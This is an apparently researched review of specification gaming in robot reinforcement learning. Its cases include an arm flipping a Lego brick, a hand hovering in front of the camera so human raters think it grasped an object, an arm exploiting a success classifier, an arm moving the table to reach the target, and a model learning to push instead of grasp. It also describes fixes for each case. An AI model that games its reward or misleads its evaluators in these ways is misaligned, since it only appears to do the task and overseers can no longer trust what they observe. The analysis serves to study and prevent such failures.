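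It is unclear how flipping the brick met the height threshold that Krakovna gave. A real Duplo brick is about 1.9 centimetres tall, or about 2.4 centimetres with its studs. If it were upside down on a table, its bottom face would be about 2.4 centimetres high, which is below that threshold. The simulated brick may have been larger, or the faulty version of the reward may have used a lower threshold. The arm may also not have turned the brick completely upside down, since Irpan wrote that it learned to "tip the red block over".

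The 2017 paper does not report how often the exploit appears. Someone could measure this by training several policies with the reference point on the brick's bottom face and others with it at the centre, then counting the flips. The experiment could use the tasks with a robot arm and snap-together bricks that Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020) released as part of dm_control, a public software package from DeepMind. Their simulation differs slightly from the 2017 one, however.

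### Starting closer to the goal

Irpan saw two ways to deal with a flipped brick. The designer can reward only a finished stack, which the agent often achieves too rarely to learn from, or keep adjusting the shaping terms until the right behaviour appears. Irpan called the second option an unfulfilling fight. Popov and colleagues had already tried another approach, changing where the episodes begin.

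In the simpler version, some episodes began with both bricks on the table and others with one brick already in the gripper, so the arm could practise stacking before it had learned to grasp. This improved the results for every reward that included some shaping. For example, some policies now learned the full task with only the fixed rewards for grasping and stacking. The arm still learned nothing with the sparse reward for stacking alone.

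The other version used a controller that could already do the task:

1. The program picked a random number of steps, from one up to the number that a complete solution usually takes.
2. The trained controller ran the arm for that many steps.
3. The learning policy took over from wherever the arm and bricks were, and had 50 steps to finish.

Some episodes therefore began just before success, when even a poor policy might complete the stack and receive the reward. As the policy learned to finish from there, the critic assigned higher values to the states just before, and the policy could learn to reach those from earlier states. In tests, the arm started from the beginning and had the usual 150 steps. With the sparse reward alone, training took less than an hour of simulated time across 16 robots.

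Flipping the brick earns nothing under this reward, because no term rewards height. The arm also loses no grasping reward when it lowers the brick. But the method needs a human demonstrator or a previously trained policy that can already stack. Popov and colleagues suggested both options and used a trained policy. If training that policy required shaping rewards, the designer would still have to get them right once.

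In the team's own tests, which used 1,000 random starts for each task, the final policies lifted the brick in 99.2% of trials, stacked a brick that was already in the gripper in 98.2%, and completed the full task in 95.5%. If lifting and stacking succeeded independently at those rates, the full task would succeed in about 97.4% of trials. The shortfall could come from grips that were good enough for lifting but awkward for stacking, or from the arm running out of time. The stacking test checked only whether the brick's centre was inside a permitted box, so the 95.5% figure depends on the size of that box.

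*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) introduced OmniReset, a method that generates useful starting states automatically, without a demonstrator. It starts each episode with the gripper somewhere in the workspace, near the object, holding the object in the air, or in contact with the object close to its goal. For the grasping positions, it calculates 1,000 possible grasp points on the object in advance. The method gives the policy no instructions for getting from one situation to another.

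The method then uses the same reward for every task. The reward increases when the task succeeds, when the object moves closer to the goal and when the gripper stays near the object, and it decreases for jerky movement and unsafe states. It has no term for lifting or grasping, so flipping a brick cannot earn a reward meant for grasping it. The method still uses some shaping, but Yin and colleagues report that performance depends little on the exact weights of the reward terms.

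In one of their tasks, the arm had to insert a drawer into a cabinet. The trained policy never took a firm hold of the drawer, but flipped it repeatedly and then pushed it in. Unlike in the Lego case, flipping was a legitimate solution, because the designers wanted the drawer in the cabinet and had not asked for a grasp.

*Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation* (2026) takes a related approach to tasks with sparse rewards. Its program samples starting states and goals that cover many ways for the robot and object to touch, adds states in between, and introduces them through a curriculum. The paper reports better learning on increasingly difficult tasks.

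Starting states can also contain errors. If the program places a gripper partly inside an object, the policy will learn from a faulty collision. Before training, Yin and colleagues therefore check each proposed state for collisions, run the simulator for a few steps to let everything settle, and discard invalid states.

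## 2017 to 2019: robots that only appear to succeed on camera

The arm that flipped the brick exploited a reward computed from exact positions in the simulator. In two other early cases, the reward came from images. In 2017, OpenAI reported that a simulated hand had learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that human raters watching the video thought it had grasped the object. In 2019, the Berkeley researcher Avi Singh showed a robot arm that got a success probability of 1.0 from an image classifier without pushing an object to its marker. The classifier had no examples of this kind of failure.

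### A reward fitted to people's choices

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily write as a formula. For example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour to give.

The method runs three processes at the same time:

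1. The policy acts in the simulator and learns from the rewards that a reward model predicts. The reward model is a neural network that starts out knowing nothing about the task.
2. The program shows a person two clips of the policy's behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or marks the pair as impossible to compare.
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the choices so far.

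The reward model gives a number for every step. Let R₁ be the sum of these numbers over the first clip and R₂ the sum over the second. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With equal sums, P is 50%. If R₁ is larger by 2, P is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P + μ₂ log(1 − P)]

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0; if the person chose the second, the values are reversed. For a tie, both are ½. The program discards pairs that the person could not compare. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

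### What a single camera leaves out

OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was meant to pick things up but learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the clip of this behavior shows a simulated hand near a yellow sphere on a platform, with a red sphere floating above. The post announced the training method, but the accompanying paper contains no grasping task.

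The trick works because a camera image has no depth. A simple camera maps a point at sideways position x, height y and distance z to the image coordinates

u = f·x/z and v = f·y/z

where f is a constant of the camera. Doubling x, y and z leaves u and v unchanged, so all the points on a straight line from the camera land on the same spot in the image. Suppose the object is 100 centimetres from the camera and the hand stops 10 centimetres short of it. The hand then looks only about 11% larger than it would at the object's distance, which is hard to notice in a short clip. The fingers also cover part of the object, just as they would in a real grasp.

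If a hovering hand and a real grasp look the same to a rater, the rater will naturally call them a tie. The preference formula's loss for a tie is smallest when P is 50%, which means that R₁ equals R₂, so this answer trains the reward model to value hovering as highly as grasping. When the rater compares the hovering hand with one clearly far from the object, hovering wins. Hovering, like flipping the brick, is also easier than a real grasp.

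In the published robot tasks, the reward model received numerical features of the simulated robot's state, and only the human raters watched the video clips. If the grasping experiment had the same design, the reward model may well have received the exact positions of the hand and the object. That would not have helped, because the raters' choices did not depend on the distance between the two.

Raters could answer "can't tell", but this was a weak safeguard because the program discards such pairs, so a policy isn't penalized for confusing the raters. The instructions for one of the published tasks, balancing a pendulum, were stricter and ranked a visible upright pendulum above one that was off the screen. A similar rule for grasping, ranking a visible grip above a hidden one, would have penalized blocking the view.

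Asking people for new comparisons throughout training did not prevent the hovering hand either, although it does prevent other exploits. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. New comparisons can correct that behaviour because a person can see that nobody is scoring, but a new clip of the hovering hand, filmed from the same angle, is as misleading as the old ones.

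OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters estimate depth. OpenAI didn't explain in its post how the raters used the lines, but presumably they could compare the hand's position with a fixed reference. A second camera at the side would have been more direct, since it would show the full 10-centimetre gap. The designer could also have asked the robot to lift the object, because an untouched object stays on its platform when the hand rises.

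The post is a first-hand report with a clip, but OpenAI did not report how many comparisons it used to train the hand, how many runs ended this way or how often the hand grasped successfully after the repair. Krakovna and colleagues and *Specification Gaming Examples* both later credited the case to the paper, where it does not appear.

### A classifier with too few failures to learn from

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, used people's judgements differently. The user supplies pictures of the finished task, such as a mug standing on a coaster. The program trains a classifier, a neural network that estimates the probability that a picture shows success. The robot then learns by reinforcement learning, with the logarithm of that probability as its reward:

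r = log p

A picture with a probability of 0.01 receives a reward of about −4.6, one with 0.5 receives about −0.7, and one with 1.0 receives the maximum, 0. A policy that reaches 1.0 without doing the task cannot increase its reward by doing it.

*Specification Gaming Examples* quotes Singh's blog post about the work, which shows such a policy. The robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. It failed, but the classifier still output 1.0. The algorithm had exploited the classifier by "moving the robot arm in a peculiar way". According to Singh, the classifier's training had not included this kind of negative example (a picture of a failure).

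The formula for training a classifier shows why that matters. Let D(x) be the probability of success that the classifier assigns to picture x. Training reduces

loss = −Σ log D(x) over successes − Σ log(1 − D(x)) over failures

A picture unlike any in either set does not affect either sum. Its score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, and reinforcement learning searches for pictures with high scores.

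Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) noted in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* that supplying useful examples of failure is time-consuming and counter-intuitive for the average user. A person who wants a mug on a coaster can easily photograph that arrangement, but would have to guess which wrong arrangements the robot will produce.

One way to collect failure examples for a success classifier is to let the robot move at random and treat everything it does as failure. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, on a task in which an arm with seven joints pushed a cylinder to a goal. They trained a classifier on 10,000 success states and 10,000 states from random movement. The classifier failed as a reward, leaving the cylinder an average of 0.25 simulator units from the goal, compared with 0.17 for a sparse reward based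 on the cylinder's true position.

Random movement rarely produces a near miss, which may explain the poor result. If the arm is near the marker in most success pictures and elsewhere in most random ones, the classifier can separate the two sets by the arm's pose and ignore the object. A policy could then score well by copying the pose. This would fit the odd arm movement in Singh's clip, though Singh did not explain it in that detail.

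### Adding failures during training

The repair was to keep training the classifier while the robot learned. Singh and colleagues studied two sources of new examples: the robot's own experience and a person's answers to queries. In a query, the program shows the person a picture from the robot's recent attempts and asks whether it shows success. The methods combine these sources differently:

| Method | Source of failures | What the person's answers add |
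|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | Collected before training | Nothing |
| RAQ | Early examples and queries | Failures the classifier lacked |
| VICE | The robot's own states during training | Nothing |
| VICE-RAQ | The robot's own states during training | More successes |

RAQ (reinforcement learning with active queries) most directly fixes the problem in the clip. If the classifier gives a picture a 0.99 probability of success and the person labels it a failure, that picture adds about 4.6 to the loss. A failure already rated at 0.01 adds only 0.01. A single answer about an exploit can therefore change the classifier a great deal.

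VICE, the method that Fu and colleagues introduced, produces failures without asking anyone. It treats every state that the current policy visits as a negative example. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, the ideal output is

D(x) = s(x) / (s(x) + n(x))

where s(x) is how common picture x is among the successes and n(x) is how common it is among the failures. An exploit has an s(x) close to zero. As the policy repeats the exploit, n(x) grows, D(x) falls and the reward disappears. In the cylinder task, VICE brought the average final distance down to 0.09.

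The weakness of VICE is that it labels all of the robot's attempts as failures, including real successes. This does little harm if the successes resemble the user's pictures, because s(x) is then large too. But the robot may complete the task in a way that the user did not photograph, perhaps with the arm at a different angle. A picture of that success would appear only among the failures, and training would push the policy away from a valid solution. In VICE-RAQ, a person can label that picture a success, which restores its score.

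The physical experiments in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* covered three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and inserting a book into a shelf. The user supplied 80 pictures of success and answered between 25 and 75 queries. The robot succeeded in 0% of attempts with the plain classifier and 100% with VICE-RAQ.

That is strong evidence for the repair as a whole, but the 0% isn't a measure of how often the robot exploited the classifier, since a policy can also fail because its reward gives it too little guidance. The team's simulated tasks, which included picking up a tennis ball and holding it 20 centimetres above the table, help to separate the effects of the two sources of examples. In the results in *Real World Robot Learning* (Singh, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, VICE-RAQ did best on all three tasks,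 although RAQ was comparable at pushing. RAQ and VICE each varied widely between the five runs, so neither source of examples was reliable alone.

For comparison with the classifier, the team also trained a policy on the cloth task using a hand-written reward based only on the robot's own state, without camera images. The policy moved the gripper to the right place, but the cloth did not end up over the box. The reward depended on the gripper's position and not on the cloth.

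Other researchers also tried to reduce the problem. Xie and colleagues trained a classifier on successes and failures from many tasks, so that it could learn a new task from five pictures of success. General-purpose reward models such as *RoboReward* (2026) now extend this use of one model for many tasks. Xie and colleagues also set the reward to zero unless the classifier was confident of success, which helps with doubtful cases but would not have stopped an exploit that the classifier gave a 1.0 probability of success. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) removed the separate reward model and trained the policy directly from examples of success and the robot's experience, which avoids the biases of a learned reward.

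### Was the pushing failure simulated?

The available record does not show whether the arm in Singh's clip was simulated or physical. None of the tasks in the 2019 paper has a green object and a red marker, and the thesis lists no figure of the failure. The clip's file name contains "pr2", the name of a two-armed research robot, but the paper's physical experiments used a different robot, a Sawyer.

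The closest published match to the clip is the cylinder task of Fu and colleagues, where a plain classifier also failed. The PR2's arms have seven joints, like the arm in that task. Training ran for 1,000 iterations with a batch size of 10,000, far more practice than a physical arm would normally get. The clip probably shows the same set-up, which would mean the failure was simulated, but the match is based on a file name and a similar task.

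### Why the repairs are not interchangeable

The clips did not show how far the hand was from the object along the camera's line of sight. Raters could not account for that distance in their answers, so asking them to compare more clips would not have corrected the hovering hand.

For the pushing arm, the object's distance from the marker was probably visible. The classifier's training data had no example, labelled as a failure, of this arm movement with a misplaced object. White lines would have made the picture clearer to a person, but the classifier would still have needed that labelled example.

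This reading assumes that the arm did not block the camera's view of the object. If it did, a person answering a query would have had the same difficulty as OpenAI's raters. A designer can test for this by showing someone the failed attempt through the camera that supplies the reward. If they recognise the failure, more labels can teach the classifier to do the same. Otherwise the designer needs another viewpoint or a sensor that measures contact.

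## 2018: an arm moves the table instead of the block

In 2018, a simulated robot arm brought a block to its target by moving the table under it. The reward correctly measured the distance from the block to the target but did not require the table to stay still. This account is based only on one line in a public list, *Specification Gaming Examples*. The entry credits Chopra and links to issue 920 in the GitHub repository of Gym, OpenAI's library of training tasks. It lists the task as FetchPush-v0 and the training method as hindsight experience replay.

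### The pushing task

FetchPush comes from the same suite as the Fetch pick-and-place task. According to *Push*, the Farama Foundation's documentation of the current version, the arm, with its gripper locked shut, has to push a block to a target on a table. The policy outputs a small gripper movement 25 times a second, so a 50-step episode lasts two seconds. The block and the target start at random places within 15 centimetres of the gripper along each horizontal axis.

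The default reward is the same as in the pick-and-place task: 0 when the block's position p is less than 5 centimetres from the target's position g, and −1 otherwise. Both positions are in global coordinates, measured from a fixed point in the simulated room. The formula does not include the gripper or the table. The policy observes 25 numbers about the gripper and the block, plus the target's position, but not the table's position.

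Suppose the table's left edge is 100 centimetres from the room's reference point, the block is at 120 and the target is at 130. The block and target have the same other coordinates.

| Event | Table edge | Block | Target | Distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 120 | 130 | 10 cm | −1 |
| The arm pushes the block 10 cm | 100 | 130 | 130 | 0 cm | 0 |
| The arm slides the table 10 cm | 110 | 130 | 130 | 0 cm | 0 |

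The target stays at 130 in the last row because its position is fixed relative to the room, not to the tabletop. The block is still 20 centimetres from the table's edge. Because of the 5-centimetre tolerance, the arm only has to slide the table a little more than 5 centimetres to earn the reward.

This works only if the block moves with the table, which requires very little friction. The block doesn't slip as long as the table's acceleration stays below the coefficient of friction times gravitational acceleration. Sliding the table 10 centimetres in one second, with equal time to speed up and slow down, requires an acceleration of 0.4 metres per second squared, so a coefficient of 0.05 is enough.

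Moving the table may also be easier to learn than pushing the block. To push a block accurately, the gripper has to get behind it and push through its centre, or the block turns and drifts aside. A table that moves with the gripper carries the block the same distance in the same direction, wherever the block is on the table. The policy then only has to move the gripper by g − p. The entry doesn't describe how the arm moved the table. The arm may have pressed down on the top and dragged it, or pushed against an edge.

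### How hindsight experience replay works

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, wanted to avoid complicated rewards like the five-part one that Popov and colleagues used for stacking Lego bricks. They kept the simple reward of 0 or −1 and changed what the program learns from failure. If the block ends up in the wrong place, the same movements would have been a success with a different target. The method works like this:

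1. The program picks a target, and the policy tries to reach it for one episode.
2. The program stores every step of the episode in a memory called the replay buffer, with the original target and the reward that the arm received.
3. It picks a substitute target from the same episode. The simplest choice is the block's final position.
4. It recalculates the reward for each step as if the substitute had been the target all along, and stores these relabelled copies too.
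5. It draws random samples from the buffer to update the critic and the policy.

The fourth step is legitimate because the target affects only the policy's actions, not the physics of the scene. Since the policy receives the target as an input, it can apply what it learned about one target to another.

In a toy problem from the paper, a program has to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, with a reward of −1 at each step until the strings match. A standard learning algorithm solved this only for strings of up to 13 bits, but with hindsight replay it solved it for 50-bit strings. The paper also tested robot tasks, including an earlier version of pushing, which the arm learned to do almost every time with hindsight replay but made no useful progress on without it.

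The team also tried shaped rewards based on the block's distance from the target, but all of them failed. In some experiments the arm learned not to touch the block, which Andrychowicz and colleagues suggested was a way to avoid the penalty for moving it in the wrong direction. Sparse rewards therefore looked like a way to prevent the problems with shaping, including those behind the flipped Lego brick. The table case shows that an arm can still game a reward with no shaping terms.

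### Why relabelling can strengthen the exploit

Relabeling an episode requires a rule that converts each state of the scene into the target it achieves. For the pushing task, Andrychowicz and colleagues used the block's position as that target, regardless of how the block got there.

Suppose the target is 10 centimetres to the right of the block, and the arm accidentally shoves the table 8 centimetres away from the robot. The block moves with the table and ends up about 12.8 centimetres from the target, so every step of the episode earns −1. In the relabelled copy, the target is the block's final position. The reward is −1 until the table has moved 3 centimetres, which brings the block within the 5-centimetre tolerance, and 0 from then on. The critic therefore learns to assign a higher value to shoving the table in this direction when the target also lies in this direction. After enough accidental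 shoves in different directions, the policy can move the table to bring the block to any target.

Without relabelling, shoving the table would count as a success only if it brought the block close to that episode's target. Relabelling helps pushing the block directly in the same way, so the outcome depends partly on which behaviour occurs more often early in training. The current version starts the block more than 10 centimetres from the gripper, and random movements can easily miss the block but are less likely to miss the table.

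Hindsight replay did not create the loophole. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that hindsight replay is unbiased if the environment has no randomness and every target state is reachable from every starting state, and shows that it can be biased in random environments. FetchPush doesn't meet the conditions of the proof exactly, partly because the policy can't observe where the table is. But bias isn't needed to explain the exploit, since moving the table does earn the reward. Another learning method that explored well enough could have found it too.

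The one-line entry also fits a less interesting explanation, in which the arm pushed the block fairly normally but pressed on the table hard enough to shift it. Someone with the trained policy could check by rerunning it with the table fixed in place. If the success rate collapsed, the policy was relying on the table's movement.

### What let the table move

In MuJoCo, a body needs joints to move, and these specify the directions in which it can slide or turn. In *body_interaction.py*, an example program for MuJoCo's Python interface, a ball can push a cylinder that has two sliding joints but not a box that has none, even though the box has only a tenth of the cylinder's mass.

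If the table in FetchPush-v0 moved, its description in the scene file must have included at least one joint. It is unclear why the designers would have included one, but it may have made the table easier to position while setting up the scene.

The way the simulator drives the arm may have made the table easier to move. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a MuJoCo constraint that pulls the gripper towards the position set by the policy, instead of simulating motors that turn the arm's joints. They acknowledged that this was not fully physically realistic. A gripper driven this way might be able to shove a table that would stop a real Fetch arm.

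The published version histories don't show whether OpenAI repaired the table. The history in *Push* starts at v1 and doesn't mention the table. Its entries cover the software the task depends on, a fault in resetting the scene, and a mismatch in the starting positions. OpenAI's list of changes to Gym records the release of the robotics tasks on 28 February 2018, and its next entry, from February 2019, includes only an unspecified "lots of bugfixes". Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes* have no entry between February 2018 and May 2019.

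The change from v0 to v1 of FetchPush is weak evidence that the table was fixed. Gym's maintainers often raised a task's version number when they changed its behaviour, and many changes besides fixing the table would have justified a new version. In 2021, for example, they raised the version number of a pendulum task after a minor correction to its physics.

### Fixing the table or moving the target with it

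The simplest repair is to remove the table's joints, which fixes it to the room. The arm then can't move the block by pushing on the table, however hard it pushes. Making the table heavier would be less reliable, because a strong enough push could still shift it.

Locking the table in place assumes that the real table won't move either. This matters because OpenAI had used these tasks to train models for physical robots before releasing them. Training with an immovable table doesn't teach a policy to avoid leaning on it. The same policy might push a light table or a trolley around, and it wouldn't have been trained to correct for that. The fix also covers only one scene. Gallouédec, Cazin and colleagues (2021) built *panda-gym*, a similar set of tasks for a different arm in a different simulator, and anyone who builds such a scene has to decide again what can move.

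The other repair is to measure the block's position relative to the table. Let t be the table's current position and t₀ its position at the start. The success criterion becomes

‖(p − t) − (g − t₀)‖ < 5 cm

This is the same as painting the target on the tabletop. In the earlier example, the block has to be 30 centimetres from the table's edge. Pushing the block properly puts it there, but if the table slides instead, the block is still only 20 centimetres from the edge and the test fails. The formula works for a table that can slide but not turn. If the table can turn, the program also has to rotate the coordinates with it.

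The new test also has a loophole. If the arm slides the table 10 centimetres to the left while the block stays at 120, the table's edge moves to 90. The block is then 30 centimetres from the edge and passes, although it has not moved in the room. The arm could do this by jerking the table hard enough for the block to slip. This is harder than carrying the block along with the table, but it would satisfy the formula.

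The two measurements fail in opposite cases:

| Event | Distance in the room | Distance relative to the table |
|---|---|---|
| The block moves 10 cm to the target and the table stays still | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| The table carries the block 10 cm to the right | 0 cm | 10 cm |
| The table slides 10 cm to the left under the block | 10 cm | 0 cm |

A designer could require both distances to be less than 5 centimetres. The two measurements differ by the table's movement, t − t₀, so an attempt that passes both tests must have moved the table less than 10 centimetres. In the example, the block would also have to travel more than 5 centimetres across the tabletop. If even a small shift is unacceptable, the designer can limit the table's movement directly, for example to 1 centimetre.

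### Conditions about the surroundings

The distance calculation in FetchPush was correct. The designers wanted the block to reach the target while the rest of the scene stayed put, but the reward covered only the block reaching the target. The 2015 experiment with the disabled gripper also depended on part of the scene staying as the researchers had left it.

*Specification Gaming Examples* includes a 2019 case in which a program playing video pinball nudged the table so that the ball kept passing over a high-scoring switch. Real pinball players nudge the table too, and the program stayed within the game's limit on how hard they can do it. The game's makers had set that limit because they expected players to move the table, whereas the FetchPush reward had no limit on moving the table.

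In a simulated game of hide-and-seek from the same list, the hiders occasionally learned to take a box and run away with it forever. The game's designers then added such a condition, a penalty for leaving the play area, which prevented this.

A general version of this remedy for a robot arm is to list the objects that the task allows to move and have the simulator check that everything else is still in place. This is easy to do in simulation, but the list has to be correct, and penalizing any movement of the other objects could again produce an arm that avoids touching anything. Setting a limit on that movement in the success criterion is safer because it doesn't penalize small bumps.

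With hindsight replay, the designer also has to apply the limit to the relabelled copies. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) says the method assumes that every state achieves some goal. That assumption is false once the table has moved too far, because the attempt should then count as a failure wherever the block is. If the program recalculates rewards from the block and target positions alone, it will still label those attempts as successes. In one of the best-performing settings that Andrychowicz and colleagues tested, the program stored four relabelled copies for every original, so a limit applied only to the originals would miss 80% of the training data.

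## 2018 to 2025: pushing and sliding where a grasp was expected

If the reward depends only on where an object ends up, a robot gets the same reward for pushing it there as for gripping and carrying it. In 2025, researchers trained a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, to put a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the arm grasped the can, carried it and set it down. After reinforcement learning, the model pushed the can there instead.

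In the FetchPush case, the arm brought the block to its target by moving the table. Here the robot gets the right object to the right place without moving the table, so only its method is in dispute.

### Two ways to reach the same point

The Fetch pick-and-place task gives a sparse reward of −1 per step until the block is near the target. If the target is on the table, 20 centimetres to the right of the block, the arm can push the block there by lowering its gripper on the block's left side and moving right. Grasping the block takes more steps, because the arm has to centre its open fingers over it, descend, close them, and carry the block across.

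Suppose the push brings the block within 5 centimetres of the target at step 20, and the slower grasp does so at step 28. The push then scores about −20 over the episode and the grasp about −28, because the penalties stop sooner for the push. The block finishes at the same point both times, so changing the 5-centimetre threshold would not distinguish the two methods.

A dense reward equal to the negative distance between the block and the target also favours pushing. An arm that lifts the block 10 centimetres before moving it sideways increases that distance from 20 centimetres to √(20² + 10²), or about 22.4. The reward per step falls from −0.20 to −0.224 before it improves, whereas a push in the right direction improves it from the first contact.

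Like flipping the Lego brick, pushing is easier to discover than grasping. If random movements push the block somewhere useful in one episode out of 20, but grasp and carry it in only one out of 2,000, the program learns from 100 useful pushes for every useful grasp.

### Where the target lies

Plappert and colleagues used the same sparse reward for three tasks and set up each scene to call for a different method. In the pushing task, the gripper is locked, so the arm cannot grasp and usually learns a mixture of pushing and rolling. In the sliding task, the target is out of reach on a slippery table, so the arm has to hit a puck and let friction stop it. In the pick-and-place task, the gripper can open and close, and the target is sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air.

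A push can reach every target on the open table and a few of those in the air. If the target is h centimetres above the centre of the resting block, the block passes the test without leaving the table when its horizontal distance from the target is less than

√(5² − h²)

If the target is 3 centimetres up, the arm has to push the block to within 4 centimetres of it horizontally. Pushing cannot succeed when the target is 5 centimetres up or higher.

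The mixture of targets limits what a policy can score by pushing alone. Suppose half the targets are on the table and the heights of the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 40 centimetres. A pushing policy can succeed on the table targets and on the one in eight airborne targets that are less than 5 centimetres up, for a maximum score of about 56%. If every target were on the table, it could score 100% on a pick-and-place task without closing the gripper. A designer can check for this by reporting success separately for each range of target heights.

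Putting every target high in the air would force the arm to grasp, but early attempts would almost never succeed. Plappert and colleagues report that training on an earlier version of the task relied on starting some episodes with the box already in the gripper. They found this unnecessary when some targets were on the table and others in the air.

They didn't explain why the mixture works, but pushing probably helps. Targets on the table provide early successes, which teach the policy to move its gripper to the block and push the block towards the target. A gripper that spends more time near the block will sometimes close on it by chance, and the airborne targets then reward lifting it, which keeps the policy from settling on pushing alone.

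A raised target gives less protection if the score includes partial credit. *GPWM* (2026), a paper on predicting how objects move, includes a picking task in which a gripper has to carry a carton, jar or similar object to a point 15 centimetres above its start and up to 15 centimetres to the side. The reward is minus the final distance from the object's centre to the target, as in the paper's pushing task. The reported score is

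progress = (d₀ − d_T) / d₀

where d₀ is the distance at the start and d_T the distance at the end. With the target a full 15 centimetres to the side, d₀ is about 21.2 centimetres. Pushing the object until it is directly below the target leaves 15 centimetres, which counts as 29% progress without any lifting. A low average score could therefore come from a few good grasps or from many pushes.

### From grasping to "pushcut"

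Li, Zuo and colleagues reported the can-and-pot case in *SimpleVLA-RL* in September 2025 and presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026. They used simulated tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. In "move can pot", the robot has to move a can next to a pot. In "place a2b left" and "place a2b right", it has to put one object to the left or right of another.

The team started from an existing model, OpenVLA-OFT. It receives a camera image, an instruction and the state of the robot's joints, and outputs 25 actions at a time. The team first trained it to imitate 1,000 demonstrations of each task, all of which followed the same routine of grasping, moving and placing. Reinforcement learning in 1,000 simulated scenarios followed:

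1. The model attempts a scenario eight times, with some randomness in its choice of actions.
2. An attempt earns 1 if the simulator reports that the task is complete, and 0 otherwise.
3. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the program discards the group, because it offers nothing to compare.
4. Otherwise, the program makes the actions from successful attempts more likely and those from failed attempts less likely.

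After this training, the model pushed the can directly to its place by the pot. It also pushed objects into position in the place a2b tasks. The team called the behaviour "pushcut", for a push-driven shortcut.

Li and colleagues tested each task in 100 scenarios that they had kept out of training. They also repeated the experiment with only 100 demonstrations per task:

| Task | 100 demonstrations: before and after reinforcement learning | 1,000 demonstrations: before and after |
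|---|---|---|
| Move can pot | 9.4% → 51.6% | 28.1% → 61.2% |
| Place a2b left | 7.8% → 25.0% | 37.5% → 45.3% |
| Place a2b right | 7.8% → 27.2% | 28.7% → 37.5% |

Without demonstrations of the task, the model's success rate stayed at 0% because it never earned a reward. The model therefore needed the grasping demonstrations to discover pushing, perhaps because they taught it to reach for the can and move towards the pot.

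The figures don't establish that pushing caused the large gain on the can task. The same training raised success at lifting a pot from 10.1% to 64.1% and at picking up two bottles from 29.7% to 68.3%, and pushing alone solves neither task. The model may also have become better at grasping cans. In the place a2b tasks, where it also learned to push, the gain after 1,000 demonstrations was less than 9 percentage points.

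Neither the 2025 version nor the conference version reports how often the model pushed. Each shows the behaviour in one sequence of pictures for the can task and one for place a2b. The team could have measured the frequency from the simulator state, for example by counting the successes in which the can never rose more than a centimetre above the table.

The team also didn't try these tasks on real robots. It tested others, such as stacking bowls and ringing a bell, with 50 attempts at each. Average success rose from 17.5% to 38.5%, which is good evidence that the training method can transfer to hardware, though it isn't evidence about pushing.

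### Why equal rewards can favour the push

Li and colleagues called pushing "a more efficient solution" and wrote that training gradually eliminates less efficient behaviour. But their reward does not measure efficiency. Unlike the Fetch reward, it has no penalty for each step, so a success earns 1 whether it takes 60 steps or 150.

A difference in reliability would be enough to explain the preference. The program converts the reward R of each attempt into an advantage, which measures how the attempt compares with the other seven:

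A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model grasps in six attempts and succeeds once, and pushes in the other two and also succeeds once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failure about −0.58:

| Method | Successes | Failures | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1 | 5 | −1.15 |
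| Push | 1 | 1 | +1.15 |

The successful grasp and the successful push receive equal credit, but the failed grasps count heavily against grasping. The policy shifts towards pushing, so the next group contains more pushes.

Speed can matter indirectly. The training formula averages over the actions in an attempt, so each action in a short success gets more weight than each action in a long one. The simulator also cuts off attempts after 200, 400 or 800 steps, depending on the task. The can task takes about 151 steps on average, so if its limit was 200, a model that failed its first grasp would have had little time for another.

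Several of the team's training settings also made it easier for the model to depart from the demonstrations. The team made the model choose actions more randomly than usual, allowed larger increases in the probability of rare actions, and removed a common penalty for drifting away from the model's starting behaviour, which was imitation of the grasping demonstrations. The team wanted to encourage new strategies, and on a separate set of long tasks the extra randomness alone raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points. None of the changes specifically favours pushing, but a designer who wanted to preserve the grasp could have kept the penalty.

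### A real arm that slid its object

*Physics-informed Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning under Hybrid Contact Dynamics* (Giammarino, Manganaris and Qureshi, 2026) reports similar behaviour on hardware. A UR5e arm had to move an object from a random position to the centre of a table. The team recorded a scripted pick-and-place controller, removed failed and poor-quality attempts, and trained its policies only on the remaining 60,000 or so steps.

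In one attempt, a trained policy slid the object along the table instead of lifting it, which counted as a success because the test measured only the object's distance from the centre of the table. Giammarino and colleagues noted that the demonstrations didn't explicitly include sliding, and suggested that the policy could exploit other ways of interacting with objects. Over 20 trials, the training method behind this policy succeeded 40% of the time with a tolerance of 3 centimetres, 50% with 5 and 65% with 10. The team did not report how many of those successes involved sliding.

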